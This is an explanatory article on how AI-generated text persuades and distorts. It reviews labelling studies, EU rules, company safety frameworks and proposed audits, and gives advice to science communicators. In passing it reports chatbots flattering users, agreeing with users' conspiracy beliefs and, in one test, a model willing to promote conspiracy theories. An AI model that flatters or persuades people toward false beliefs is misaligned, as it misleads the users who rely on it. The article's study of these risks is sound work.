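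Telling people that AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some saw a label crediting an expert AI model, some saw one crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no clear difference to that shift, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it.

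Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, notes that the data are from 2024 and that older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers had also corrected errors in the messages and avoided the most polarising issues. Readers had little reason to reject a sound argument because of who wrote it, so believing the labelled messages wasn't a failure of judgement, but a label can't replace a fact-check.

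Earlier studies were less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes two of them. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited an AI. In the other, the label lowered people's opinion of an adviser's competence but not their willingness to use the advice. People's opinion of a source is a separate measurement from how much it influences them. The CDC experiment by Long and colleagues found that credibility fell, but Gallegos and colleagues didn't measure credibility. A label can therefore hurt an honest organisation's reputation without protecting anyone from a persuasive falsehood.

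### Laws, safety frameworks and audits

Hedrih reports that laws and proposals in the European Union and the United States already include rules on disclosing AI-generated content. These rules respect people's right to know what they are reading, whether or not they improve accuracy. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only where they distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot designed to trick people into dangerous decisions, but it is poorly suited to most distortion in ordinary use, where a model gives a wrong date, flatters someone or overstates a finding without anyone intending it.

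AI companies also have their own safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assessed its August 2026 models for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and the ability to improve AI itself, but not for persuasion. The framework covers severe harm, and a model that slightly shifts many people's opinions may never cause harm that severe in any single conversation.

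Companies can still test whether a model will try to persuade people of something harmful. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments amount to such a test, which GPT-5.2 mostly passed and the standard GPT-4o failed. A company could run the same requests with simulated users before every release. This would cost little and mislead nobody, but it would measure only whether the model is willing to persuade, because testing whether its arguments work requires real people. A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories may also still agree with a user who brings one up.

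Kidd and Birhane asked for audits that also measure how much users trust a model's outputs. The published company tests count errors and sycophantic replies but not the false beliefs that result, and counting those beliefs can change which model looks safer. For example, if one model gets 10% of answers wrong and users believe 40% of its wrong answers, they are misled by 4% of all its answers. If another gets only 5% wrong but sounds so reliable that users believe 90% of its wrong answers, they are misled by 4.5%.

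| Invented data, per 100 answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | 4.0 |
| Second model | 5 | 4.5 |

The second model makes half as many mistakes but leaves users with slightly more false beliefs. It also gives five more right answers, so users may still be better off with it. An audit could measure both effects by testing people on a set of questions before and after they use each model, with a control group that uses a search engine. It could repeat the test some weeks later and ask how sure people are of each answer.

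### What science communicators can do

Press officers and science writers can help limit distortion by writing text that stays accurate when chatbots shorten it. For example, "In a trial of 120 adults with mild hay fever, the spray reduced symptoms" puts the result and its limits in one sentence, so a summary is less likely to drop the limits than if they came two paragraphs later. Writers can test a draft by asking several chatbots to summarise it and checking whether the summaries keep the limits.

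Communicators who use a model to summarise a paper should check the summary against the paper themselves. They should look for past tense changed to present, a broader group of patients than the paper describes, and advice or safety claims the paper never made. Asking the model to be accurate does not replace this check, because that request made several models overgeneralise more.

An organisation that runs its own chatbot, such as a hospital or a museum, can show the source passage behind each claim and link to the full document for anything complicated. A second AI's assurance that the answer is correct would be quicker to read than the passages, but relying on it would probably let more errors through. When the chatbot expresses doubt, it should say what is uncertain about the specific claim. A parent asking about a spray learns much more from "The trial included no children, so we don't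 know whether the spray helps them" than from a standing notice that AI can make mistakes.

Someone correcting another person's false belief should first ask for that person's reasons, as Costello and colleagues did. A chatbot can help prepare an answer to those reasons, as long as someone who knows the subject checks it.

Communicators who disclose that they used AI should say what it did and who checked the result, since people otherwise tend to assume that AI did everything. Communicators may lose some trust by disclosing AI use. They shouldn't expect the disclosure to make readers more careful, so someone has to check the result before publication.
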